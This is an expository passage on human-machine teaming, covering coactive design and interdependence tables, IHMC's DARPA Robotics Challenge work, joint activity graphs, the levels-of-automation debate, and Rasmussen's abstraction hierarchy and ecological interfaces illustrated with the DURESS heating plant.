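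Whichever design an engineer chooses, the machine has to make its refusal obvious. Otherwise the pilot may think the controls have failed, and the programmer may think the folder is gone.

### When two people disagree

In the fourth case in Layton and colleagues' experiment, a single thunderstorm near Dallas was drifting slowly north-east. Seventeen of the 30 pilots went north of it. Ten went south, which used 368 pounds more fuel and took three minutes longer but kept them out of the storm's path. The other three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. If two of these pilots directed the same planner, they could give it contradictory instructions even though both were competent.

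NASA's procedure avoided this by having the ground operator and the pilot agree on an airport before the operator sent the route. The pilot then asked air traffic control to approve it. This works when the people involved are already talking to each other.

A coding agent on a shared project may take instructions from people who aren't coordinating with each other. Suppose one programmer tells it to keep an old feature working, and an hour later another tells it to remove the feature. If the agent follows the latest instruction without telling the first programmer, she will still believe that hers holds. Klein and colleagues describe breakdowns of common ground that begin this way. Giving one programmer the final say settles what the agent should do, but the agent still has to tell the other programmer which instruction it is following.

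Limits are easier to reconcile than goals. If one programmer forbids changes to the database and the other forbids new software packages, the agent can obey both. When the goals conflict, the agent should pause that part of the work, tell both people, and, if it can, work out what each option would require. The two pilots could then decide whether staying out of the storm's path was worth 368 pounds of fuel and three minutes.

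## Interdependence and coactive design

Coactive design is an approach from Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and their colleagues, many of them at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida. Designers first work out the interdependence in a job, meaning the ways in which one party's work needs, or gains from, what another party does. They then give the machine abilities to suit that interdependence. Engineers often settle how much a machine will do by itself before they think about how people will see and redirect its work, which Johnson and his colleagues think is the wrong order.

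Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues introduced the approach in a paper titled *Coactive Design*. Their main reason is that the help one party gives has to be help the other can use. If a person is going to help a robot navigate, the robot's navigation program has to accept outside guidance. A program that turns camera images into movements in a single step can't use that guidance, and its engineers may have to rebuild it. The group accepts that an agent needs a minimum of autonomy, because without it the agent would only burden a team.

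*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. A coding agent could work all night without help and with every permission it needs, yet be unable to use a correction sent while it is working. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat the ability to give and take help as a separate dimension of a machine's design.

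### Required and opportunistic dependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in a longer article also titled *Coactive Design*, start from capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do something competently alone. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it and recognise the can, and have enough charge to get back. If it lacks any of these capacities, it depends on somebody else.

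The group calls dependence hard when it is required because one party can't do the task alone. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Soft dependence is opportunistic. The party could manage alone, but help would make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. From their own observations, not measurements, the group suspects that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependence.

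The standard that the work has to meet can determine whether a dependency is optional or necessary. If a robot takes two minutes to fetch a soda, help is optional when the person can wait but necessary when they want the soda within 30 seconds. A designer therefore has to set the standard before classifying the dependencies.

Meeting one dependence can also create another, so designers have to repeat their analysis each time they add something. For example, a blind person may rely on a guide dog to get around obstacles, but the dog then relies on the person to choose where they are going.

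### The interdependence analysis table

The method's main tool is a table, which a designer fills in as follows:

1. Break the job into tasks, and write next to each one the capacities it needs, such as sensing, knowledge, decisions or physical actions.
2. List the possible arrangements of the team. In each arrangement, one party performs the task and the others support it.
3. Rate each party on each capacity, using four colours that mean different things for performers and supporters.
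4. Read across the rows to find the workable ways of sharing each task, and choose which of them to support.
5. For each choice, work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Has to help |
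| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It could avoid obstacles, but it couldn't always tell whether something in its way was passable. A person could help with that judgement, so the robot is yellow as performer and the person is yellow as supporter. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), their answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask before it drives on, so that the person can count on having a say (predictability). Fong met all three requirements by having the robot send a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

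### A robot and a valve

Suppose a two-legged robot has to close a valve in a damaged plant. Its operator is far away, sees only what the robot's sensors send, and works with a half-second delay. In the table below, "operator performs" means that the operator does the task by controlling the robot remotely. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Task | Capacity needed | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
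|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Recognise the right valve among several | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
| Judge reach | Work out whether the hand can get to the wheel | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Grasp | Place the hand and close it on the wheel | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Turn | Push hard without falling over | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Confirm | Tell whether the flow has stopped | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |

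The robot can pick out round wheels but can't read their labels, so it needs the operator to find the right one. It can calculate its own reach, whereas a person guessing from video will sometimes be wrong. Either can place the hand, but neither does so reliably. Once the robot starts to push, the operator can't correct its balance because of the delay. Afterwards, the robot has counted its turns but can't detect whether water is still flowing. The operator can check by looking at the pipe, unless the robot's hand is in the way.

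With these ratings, the robot can't finish the job alone, because it needs help to find the valve and confirm that it is closed. The operator can't do the whole job by remote control either, because the operator can't turn the valve remotely. They can share the job in 108 ways, counting each possible performer with and without optional help: there are three ways to find the valve, three to judge reach, four to grasp, one to turn and three to confirm.

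The table can also help engineers decide where to spend money. Nobody can help the robot while it is turning the wheel, so they have to make that step reliable. They can skip teaching it to read labels. For the grasp, it makes sense to support both performers. If each succeeds 80 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, letting one try after the other fails raises the success rate to 96 per cent. The gain would be smaller if most failures came from a slippery wheel, which would make both likely to fail.

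A designer might then choose one arrangement for each row and derive these requirements:

| Task | Arrangement | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator picks from wheels that the robot outlines | Live video with the outlines | The robot waits for a choice before it walks | One click sets the target for all later steps |
| Judge reach | Operator proposes a hand position and the robot checks it | A virtual arm drawn in that position | The arm turns red if the robot can't reach | The operator can drag the arm or move the robot |
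| Grasp | Either tries, and the other helps | The hand and wheel from any angle | A preview of the next movement | The operator can change, repeat or skip a movement |
| Turn | Robot only | Whether it is still turning | It stops after an agreed number of turns | The operator can stop it early |
| Confirm | Operator judges and the robot provides a clear view | The pipe, and the number of turns made | The robot holds on until the operator answers | The operator can order another turn or a release |

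The turning row has requirements even though the operator can't help with turning, because the operator has to know when to start checking the pipe. The colours don't determine any of this automatically. Different screens could meet the same requirements, and Johnson and colleagues expect choosing among them to remain more of an art than a science. They also advise showing only enough to support the chosen arrangements.

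### More autonomy in a block game

The group studied interdependence in a simple computer game, Blocks World for Teams. Coloured blocks are scattered through nine rooms, and the players have to deliver them to a drop-off area in a set colour order. Each player can see only the room they are in.

In a pilot study with 12 people and no machines, Johnson and colleagues listened to how teams of two to eight players communicated. The players only had to find and deliver blocks, but about 60 per cent of their communication was extra information, such as where a colour was or how a delivery was going. This information became more prominent as the order of colours got more complicated. An agent that silently fetched blocks would have left out most of what the human players told each other. The group inferred that these messages were important because they were frequent, but talking was easy in this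 game, so some of the messages may not have mattered.

The group then tested the effect of giving an agent more autonomy without adding support for coordination. The added autonomy can spare the person some work, but it can also make the agent harder to follow. They concluded that more autonomy doesn't always improve the whole system, even in a game this simple, and that on complicated problems the loss of visibility may outweigh the work saved. This is a useful counterexample, but to show that poor coordination is to blame, an experimenter would have to keep the agent's autonomy the same, add the missing support and see whether performance improves. The group believes the result extends to real work, based on research on human teams and their own experience in the field.

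### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Coactive design had a more public trial in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop robots that could help after disasters. In the first phase, in 2013, twenty-six teams each operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose and open a valve. Each team attempted five versions of each task.

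The IHMC team, which included Johnson, used the interdependence table to plan its system and came first with 52 points out of 60, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. DARPA had restricted how much data teams could send, in order to encourage autonomy. Johnson and colleagues chose to accept a penalty for sending more because they judged that coordination justified it.

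Their account of picking up the hose shows the method in use. The team first recorded a successful attempt as a script and had the robot play it back, but this failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, as the table had shown, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time and preview each action, but a bad step still meant abandoning the script and writing a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

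During the five hose runs in the contest, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them needed no intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run to check them and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1 per cent moved individual joints, and the team says that three of the five runs would have failed without that option. The least-used option was therefore essential, which is another reason not to judge the importance of messages in the block game by how often they were sent.

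The later phases used real robots. By Johnson's account, IHMC came second in the December 2013 Trials, in a field that included 16 other teams. In the 2015 Finals, 23 teams' robots had to complete eight tasks, including turning a valve. Only three robots completed all eight within the hour, according to *DARPA Challenge lessons feed new projects*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles. The Robot Report lists KAIST of South Korea first, IHMC second and Carnegie Mellon University third. The team's retrospective, *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017), reports that IHMC placed first or second in all three phases.

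This is an impressive record, but we can't tell from it how much the method contributed. IHMC differed from its rivals in its engineers, operators, practice and software as well as its design method. For instance, it worked hard on walking because the table showed that the operator couldn't help the robot balance, but good engineers might have done that anyway. The people who used the method had also invented it, and a team that learned it from an article might get less out of it.

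Some rivals seem to have arrived at similar designs in other ways. The Robot Report describes the Carnegie Mellon team's approach as similar to IHMC's. The team's leader said that the robot did what it was good at and the human did what the human was good at, which sounds more like an ordinary division of labour than coactive design. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have devised their interface without the method, and claim only that the method makes such results easier to repeat. Testing that claim would mean giving several groups of engineers the same robot and deadline, and teaching the method to half of the groups.

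### Joint activity graphs

The table helps people design a system, but a robot can't run it. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from IHMC, introduces joint activity graphs, which describe shared work in a form that software can execute. Each activity is a set of five things, (*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*):

- *J* is the set of smaller activities it breaks into, each with a graph of its own.
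- *s* is a synthesis function, a rule for combining their results.
- *I* and *O* are the activity's inputs and outputs.
- *B* is a set of bindings, which record whose output becomes whose input.

Closing the valve could be an activity with the five rows of the table as its parts. Its synthesis function would be "and", because every part has to succeed. Grasping could itself have two parts, the robot's attempt and the operator's, joined by "or". A binding would pass the valve's position from finding to grasping, so grasping couldn't begin until somebody had found the valve. Activities can otherwise run in parallel.

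The bindings also help software decide who needs which information. Information is relevant to an activity if the activity is under way and the information matches one of its inputs, or an input to earlier work whose results it uses. If the operator notices that the robot has misjudged the valve's position, the correction is relevant to whoever is trying to grasp the valve.

The same graph can serve different teams because it doesn't specify who does what. A program called the JAG Engine keeps track of who is taking part in each activity and applies the team's strategy as the work proceeds.

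The IHMC researchers tried this in a version of capture the flag for drones and immobile "smart mines", which the drones could carry into position. Simulated teams ranged from 5 to 23 machines, and all used the same graph. The researchers also ran games with real machines, five or six to a side. When opponents disabled the drones going for the flag, others detected that no teammate was pursuing it and took over. Drones also planned routes around enemies that only a teammate had detected, although nobody had written a specific rule for this.

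The graph didn't cover how to handle interruptions, so designers had to add that. In one failure, a drone carrying a mine switched to the flag when a teammate was disabled. It kept trying to pick up the flag but couldn't, because it still had the mine. The researchers had to treat interruption as a separate procedure, with steps for tidying up the old task before starting a new one.

The article claims that these teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones and coped better with lost messages and lost members, but it supports this with descriptions of play rather than scores. People could in principle use the engine through a screen where they accept, reject or change its proposals. Because all the players were machines, though, the games didn't test whether people could follow what the engine was doing.

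### The dispute over levels of automation

Coactive design is partly a reaction to scales that rank machines by how much they do alone. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, after studying underwater robots. Its usual short form has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

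Johnson and colleagues object that a machine's level of autonomy depends on where somebody draws the boundary of its task. A car that could drive a set course by itself was fully autonomous at that task, but it couldn't go out and buy groceries. If the task is small enough, almost any machine is fully autonomous. A higher level also doesn't always mean more power. A computer that offers a list of options ranks below one that chooses, but if the person has no other way to learn the options, whoever compiles the list may effectively make the decision.

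They also think levels give designers too little guidance. At one level in the original scale, the computer informs the person in time to stop it, but the functions listed for that level don't include stopping. Similarly, a designer who knew that the valve robot was at level 6 still wouldn't know that the operator needs to see behind the robot's hand.

Some of this criticism concerns how people have used the scale. Sheridan and Verplank wrote it for a single decision, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens answered part of the criticism by rating a machine separately on gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Johnson and colleagues reply that this still leaves out how the parties depend on each other.

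David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed the levels of automation framework in the lead paper of a journal's special issue. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discusses, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning welcome his willingness to include teamwork and trust in the models. On that view, the framework can be extended to cover the concerns behind coactive design.

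Levels of autonomy are also convenient for experiments, because a researcher can vary them while keeping the task the same. *Is it me or is it us* did this with 94 people, who worked with agents of no, partial and high autonomy. The results partly support both sides. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent had partial autonomy, collaboration and humanlike cues did more than further autonomy to make it seem part of the team.

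Jamieson and Skraaning point out that predicting how people will perform at a given level of automation takes data on human performance. They quote a complaint from 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines simply presumed such data would exist. Coactive design has this problem too, because the colours in an interdependence table rest on similar judgements about performance. Yellow for a grasp could mean that it fails one time in five or one time in fifty, and a designer who wrongly rates the robot green may leave out the help it needs. IHMC revised its table as the system developed, which helps where a team can run trials. Two groups could also fill in the same table separately to see how often they choose the same colours.

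## Describing the work domain

An interdependence table starts with a list of tasks, so it covers only the tasks a designer has thought of. Jens Rasmussen wanted a description that would still help when something unanticipated happened. He proposed starting with the work domain, which is what people and machines control, and describing its purposes and constraints instead of the tasks people perform on it. For the robot in the damaged plant, the work domain would be the pipes, valves and water, regardless of who was trying to close the valves.

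Rasmussen's reason for describing the work domain came from accidents. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, explain that operators handle familiar events from practice, and rare but foreseen ones with the procedures and automatic controls that designers have provided. When nobody has foreseen an event, operators have to improvise. Reviewers at Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø had examined 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when people met unfamiliar situations that designers hadn't anticipated, or couldn't have. In normal conditions, experienced operators could often make up even for a poor display.

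Accidents are a biased sample of the trouble in a plant, because events that designers have prepared for are less likely to end in an accident. The reviews therefore can't show how much of that trouble is unforeseen. But they do suggest that preparing for a longer list of events would still miss some dangerous ones.

A designer can list the relationships between measurements that hold when a plant is working properly, even though unforeseen events, and the information each would require, can't be listed. These relationships follow from the laws of nature, how the plant was built and what it is for. For example, water that enters a tank that doesn't leak must either leave through the outlet or raise the level. When something breaks, at least one of these relationships normally fails. An operator who can see all of them can notice the failure without being able to name the fault.

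### The five levels of DURESS

Rasmussen organised these constraints in an abstraction hierarchy, a description of the work domain at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical form. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) develop one for DURESS, a simulated heating plant that Vicente used to develop and test displays. Two streams of water supply two reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet an outside demand that can change. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters, all of which take time to have an effect.

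| Level | What it describes | The 40 °C reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for, and what it must avoid | Supply enough water at 40 °C without spilling it, boiling it or damaging the equipment |
| Abstract function | The underlying causes, here the flows of mass and energy | Water in, stored and out; heat in, stored and out |
| General function | The ordinary engineering functions that produce those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and releasing water |
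| Physical function | The equipment, its settings and its connections | A heater, a reservoir and two supply streams, each with a pump and three valves |
| Physical form | What the equipment looks like and where it is | The position of each valve and the route of each pipe |

For anything in the hierarchy, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works. The heater is there to heat the water, which adds the energy needed to keep the supply at 40 °C. Moving down the hierarchy explains how the plant keeps the water at that temperature. It balances the energy that enters and leaves, and adds energy with a heater. The effects of a fault spread to the levels above. For example, a hole in the reservoir reduces the stored water and heat, and eventually threatens the supply.

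One piece of equipment can serve several functions, and one function can use several pieces of equipment. Either stream can supply either reservoir, so if a pump fails, the operator can feed both reservoirs from the other stream. But opening a valve for one reservoir may change the flow to the other. Engineers could prevent this by giving each reservoir its own stream, but that would remove the backup.

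Another side effect follows from the purposes themselves, so rearranging the pipes would not prevent it. Temperature depends on the heat per kilogram of water, so an operator who increases the flow of cold water to meet demand also cools the reservoir unless the heater is turned up.

The analyst can also divide the domain into wholes and parts, which is a separate dimension from the five levels. A stream can appear as a single source of water, or as three valves and a pump. Moving from the plant to one valve narrows the description but doesn't necessarily make it more physical. For example, the mass of water passing through that valve is an abstract description, while the location of the whole plant is a physical one. In *Coping with complexity*, Rasmussen and Lind (1981) proposed using both dimensions so that a computer could combine a plant's measurements into information that would help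 operators during disturbances.

People seem to reason in ways that fit the hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of programmers, nuclear operators and electronics repairers, most of whom started with the function of the whole system and then narrowed their search. Someone repairing a television might first establish that the power supply has failed, then examine only the components that serve it. In *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006) found that managers mostly worked at the levels of purpose and abstract function, while operational staff worked at the two physical levels. These findings are encouraging, but sorting people's remarks into five predefined levels tends to make the remarks appear to fit the hierarchy.

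### A missing 210 kilowatts

The abstract function level of DURESS comes down to two balances for each reservoir:

- Change in mass = water in − water out
- Change in heat = heat in − heat out

Heat enters with the incoming water and from the heater, and it leaves with the outgoing water. Suppose that 5 kg of water enters every second at 10 °C, the same amount leaves at 40 °C, and neither the level nor the temperature is changing. It takes 4.19 kJ to heat a kilogram of water by one degree, so the heater has to supply 5 × 4.19 × 30, or about 629 kW. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the simulation.)

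Now suppose the heater still reads 629 kW and the flows are the same, but the water leaves at a steady 30 °C. It carries away only 5 × 4.19 × 20 = 419 kW more than it brought in, so about 210 kW is unaccounted for. If instead the reservoir held 1,000 kg of water and was warming by 3 °C a minute, that heat would be going into the stored water and there might be no fault.

From the balance, the operator can tell that there is a fault but not what it is. The heater may be delivering less than its reading, heat may be escaping through damaged insulation, or a faulty thermometer may be reading 10 °C when the incoming water is at 0 °C. A leak is unlikely because the level is not falling. The operator can decide between the remaining explanations without needing a procedure for a 210 kW loss, by moving down the hierarchy to check the heater's electric current, the outside of the tank and the temperature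 of the supply.

The fault has broken a relationship that depended on the equipment, namely that all the power shown on the heater's reading goes into the water. The law of conservation of energy still holds, so the operator can also use it to find a remedy. If the heater is really delivering 419 kW, cutting the flow to about 3.3 kg a second would bring the water back to 40 °C. If customers need the full 5 kg a second, the operator has to choose between the two purposes or find more heat.

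The balances are only as accurate as the sensors. A thermometer error of half a degree shifts the heat balance by about 10 kW, so a loss of 210 kW would stand out but a loss of 10 kW could go unnoticed. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, added increasing amounts of error to the sensors in a later version of DURESS to see how much the error affected operators.

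The method is also limited by what the analyst chose to describe. If a pump leaks a little oil into the water, both balances will still look normal. The operator will see the problem only if the analyst listed clean water among the purposes and somebody installed a way to measure it. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that a fault may make a property important that the designer left out. The method can therefore reveal an unforeseen fault only if the fault disturbs a constraint that the analyst included.

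### Compared with a list of tasks

In classic task analysis, as Vicente and Rasmussen describe it, the analyst finds one sequence of actions for each task and designs the equipment to suit it. The sequence for starting up DURESS might be to open the valves in one stream, start its pump, wait for water to reach the reservoir and then turn on the heater. The order matters because heating an empty reservoir damages it.

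A beginner would probably do better with this list than with an abstraction hierarchy. But if the pump doesn't start, the list doesn't help any further, while the hierarchy shows that the other stream can supply the same reservoir. The list also favours one way of working. Some operators may prefer to give each reservoir its own stream, and others may prefer to feed both reservoirs from one stream. Both methods can work, but a display designed around one may hinder operators who use the other.

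The hierarchy doesn't specify what to do first or how much time there is. An operator with thirty seconds to prevent damage needs a procedure, preferably a practised one. A plant therefore needs both kinds of description, and the hierarchy matters most when no procedure covers the situation.

The contrast is less sharp with cognitive task analysis, Sanderson's name for the methods Woods and his colleagues use. These researchers look for the strategies behind people's actions and for patterns that hold across industries. But they start by observing work, and Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, think this creates two problems for designers: observations depend on the events that happened to occur and on the equipment people had.

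One example is Hutchins's detailed record of how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position. During his study, the ship's gyrocompass failed and the crew reorganised the work considerably. His record of the normal procedure no longer matched what they did, although the ship still had to avoid the same hazards.

### Separating the controller from the controlled

The DURESS hierarchy describes only the plant and not its operator, though an analyst can trace on it what a particular person did. Leaving out the operator fits poorly with the idea of a joint cognitive system, and with Woods's view that people, their tools and the outside world can't be understood separately.

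Vicente and Rasmussen base their justification on control theory, which holds that any good controller must contain or be a model of what it controls. A designer therefore needs an accurate account of the plant whether a person, a program or both will run it, since the same two balances apply in every case. Naikar and colleagues add that a description that does not assume who is in control treats people and machines as a single entity, much as Hollnagel and Woods wanted.

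Norros and Salo think the joint-system view treats the environment as external and overlooks what it makes possible. Naikar and colleagues reply that a system's performance depends so closely on its environment that designers have to analyse both. This is reasonable, but they are conceding that neither analysis is enough alone.

Automation makes the separation harder to maintain. Suppose an automatic controller sets the heater's power to keep the water at 40 °C, and 210 kW of heat begins to escape through the insulation. The controller raises the power from 629 to about 839 kW, and the temperature stays at 40 °C. Someone who watches only the temperature will see no problem, as with the level wings of Flight 006. The heat balance shows the loss at once, because 839 kW is going in and only 629 kW is coming out with the water.

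A good description of the work domain can help people notice when automation is silently compensating. But the operator also needs to know whether the controller will sound an alarm, cut the flow or switch itself off when the heater reaches full power. The hierarchy includes the heater's maximum power, which is a fact about the plant, but leaves out how the controller will respond. Describing the plant separately is a useful first step, as long as the analyst later adds the controllers.

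### Cost, disagreement and human intentions

Analysing a whole work domain takes a lot of effort, which may be one reason people have cited the method more than they have used it. Bisantz and Vicente remarked in *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) that there were "surprisingly few examples" of its application. Naikar and colleagues accept that the effort is an obstacle, especially when the system includes many people and machines, and suggest a coarser analysis. Some of them had analysed military aircraft in detail to design the crews' teamwork, and thought afterwards that the final design depended more on their general picture of the work than on the details. They admit that they can't be sure, because the detailed work may have given them that general picture.

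Two analysts may also describe the same domain differently. Vicente and Rasmussen say that the choice of levels depends on the observer's knowledge and interests, although some levels may seem natural. In their 1990 article, they argue that experiments should determine only the form of a display, and that its content "can, and should, be evaluated analytically". This makes disagreement between analysts more serious, because no experiment would decide between their hierarchies.

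In DURESS, the analysts can settle most disputes by checking the equations. In other domains, they could take a set of past incidents that neither had used and check whether each hierarchy included the constraint that failed. This would test the content of the hierarchies empirically, whatever Vicente and Rasmussen thought about the need for such a test. It would at least show which description was less complete, though not which was easier to use.

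Work domains are hardest to describe when people's intentions matter more than physics. Rasmussen (1985), in *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, distinguished causal systems from intentional ones and discussed the hierarchy's role in each. His chapter *A cognitive engineering approach to the modelling of decision making* (1986) applied a broader framework to offices, libraries and emergency management as well as process plants.

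Some of the constraints on ambulance dispatchers are as firm as physical laws. An ambulance can't be at two addresses at once, and the number available is always the total minus the number in use or out of service. Other constraints are policies, such as treating a heart attack before a broken leg. Dispatchers can ignore a policy, and managers can change it overnight.

Naikar and colleagues argue that an organisation's values and resources still limit what people can do, even when formal procedures no longer fit. They cite a study in which most of the firefighters interviewed reported breaking standard procedures to serve the organisation's wider goals and values. This supports the idea that purposes can still guide people when procedures don't fit, although people may give a flattering account of why they broke a rule. In such domains, a hierarchy can still organise what matters and show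 the available options. It is less useful for detecting problems, because a broken policy doesn't produce a measurable discrepancy such as a missing 210 kW.

### Cognitive work analysis for people and AI

Work domain analysis is the first of five stages in cognitive work analysis, the framework that grew out of Rasmussen's research and Vicente's textbook. Naikar and colleagues propose using the whole framework to design systems of people and AI. The stages are:

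1. Work domain: the purposes and constraints of the thing controlled.
2. Activity: what has to be achieved in situations that recur.
3. Strategies: the possible ways to achieve it, including ways that would be too laborious for a person.
4. Social organisation and cooperation: who could do each part of the work.
5. Competencies: the abilities that each person or machine would need.

The first three stages don't distinguish people from machines. In the fourth, analysts consider which people or machines *could* do the work, rather than which do it now or should. Naikar and colleagues have two main reasons for working in this order. People still had little experience of working with AI in 2023, and the technology was changing quickly, so current practice was a poor guide to design. They also think the usual methods focus on one person, one machine and one narrow task, while an emergency involves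 many of each. Since nobody can plan every division of work in advance, they want designers to leave room for people and machines to reorganise the work themselves.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical ambulance service. Two calls come in, one about a broken leg and one about a heart attack. The program sends the nearest crew with first-aid training to the broken leg and the nearest one able to perform resuscitation to the heart attack. That plan is acceptable on a busy night, but on a quieter one the dispatcher may notice that the first crew is closer to the heart attack and send both crews there so that somebody can begin helping sooner. A system that allowed the dispatcher only to approve or reject the program's plan would make that change harder.

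The example is plausible, but a designer could probably have come up with it after an afternoon of talking to dispatchers. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that cognitive work analysis could produce a self-organising system of people and AI. Analysts had used parts of it to specify automation and to design human teams for surveillance aircraft. These successes are relevant, but a human crew member who takes over a colleague's job can usually explain why, and can be expected to notice if the colleague objects.

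The freedom to reorganise also makes coordination harder. In another example from Naikar and colleagues, a driver gets around a blocked road by crossing a golf course, and the program works out a new route from there. The analysis can establish that the driver is able to do this, but not how the dispatcher will find out. A dispatcher who still expects the ambulance to take the old route may send a second one unnecessarily. Naikar and colleagues leave the means of communication between people and machines to further research.

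## Ecological interfaces

An ecological interface is a display that makes the work domain's constraints directly visible. In the DURESS example, it would let an operator see that the heat doesn't balance without having to calculate it. The missing 210 kW is easy to find on paper, but an operator with one dial for each sensor would have to read the flow, two temperatures and the heater's power and then do the multiplication, probably while something else was going wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen thought the designer should do most of this work in advance.

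Ecological interfaces take their name from the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who studied how people and animals guide their movements by what they see. Operators of a power plant can't see most of what matters to them. To illustrate this problem, Vicente and Rasmussen asked readers in 1990 to imagine tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. Fifteen dials give three coordinates each for the shoe, the two laces and the two arms. The dials show all the positions, but tying the shoe would be very hard, and so would noticing that a lace had broken.

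### Skills, rules and knowledge

The proposal rests on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour:

- Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that people perform without working it out, such as steering a car round a bend.
- Rule-based behaviour is recognising a familiar sign and doing what usually works. An operator sees the water cooling and turns up the heater.
- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, because no familiar rule fits. An operator tries to work out where 210 kW has gone.

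The same task can call for different kinds of behaviour from different people, since an experienced operator may follow a familiar rule where a newcomer has to reason out what to do.

Skills and rules rely mainly on perception, which is fast and takes little effort but works only in situations people know. Reasoning can cope with new situations, but it is slow and sometimes goes badly wrong. In their 1992 article, Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but their answers varied more than ten times as much as those made by eye, because some errors were extreme.

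People also tend to rely on how a display looks, even when it is a poor guide to the process. In a 1981 experiment by Hollnagel, control engineers often treated a process as if it were physically arranged the way the display showed it. At Three Mile Island, operators judged how much water was in the cooling system from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This normally worked. During the accident, steam formed in the system and the level became unreliable, but the operators kept using it and concluded that the pressurizer held a great deal of water when it was mainly full of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, a new situation in which people apply their usual rules without the usual success.

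They therefore wanted displays that don't make people reason harder than the task requires but still support reasoning when it is needed. They proposed one design principle for each kind of behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Principle | On the DURESS display |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Let operators act directly on the display, and group its parts the way practised movements are grouped | Operators drag a pointer to set a valve or heater, and click on a pump to switch it |
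| Rule-based | Match each constraint to one consistent visual cue | A leaning line always means that the amount of water or heat should be changing |
| Knowledge-based | Show the whole abstraction hierarchy, as a model of the plant that operators don't have to keep in their heads | Goals, balances, flows and equipment settings are visible together |

The idea of grouping comes from skilled performers. An experienced musician reads several notes as one pattern and plays them as one movement, and operators of a complicated plant might likewise handle several settings as a unit. DURESS is simple enough not to need such grouping.

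At Three Mile Island, a display that followed the second principle would have shown directly that the coolant had reached the pressure and temperature at which it boils. Beltracchi, an engineer, designed such a display for nuclear plants. It plots the steam cycle by temperature and entropy. By 1990 a plant had installed it, and the operators had responded well.

### Drawing the two balances

The Vicente and Rasmussen display for DURESS has one shape for each reservoir's water and another for its heat. The designers based the water shape on a funnel. A bar along the top shows how much water is coming in, and a bar along the bottom shows how much is going out. A line joins the ends of the bars, and a scale at the side shows how much water the reservoir holds. If 5 kg enters and leaves every second, the line is vertical. If only 4 kg enters while 5 kg leaves, the top is narrower than the bottom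 and the line leans, so the operator can see that the level should be falling. The more the line leans, the faster the level should change.

The heat shape works the same way, except that its top bar has two parts, one for the heat in the incoming water and one for the heat from the heater. In the example of the missing 210 kW, with all heat measured relative to water at 0 °C, the top bar reads about 840 kW, with 630 from the heater and 210 from the incoming water, while the bottom bar reads about 630. The line leans as though the reservoir were gaining heat, but the scale at the side isn't moving. An operator who notices this contradiction knows there is a fault, though not necessarily what it is.

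Between the two shapes is a diagonal line that converts heat into temperature. A horizontal line runs from the heat scale to the diagonal, and a vertical line drops from there to a temperature scale. The diagonal gets steeper as the reservoir fills, because the same heat has to warm more water:

temperature = heat stored ÷ (mass of water × 4.19)

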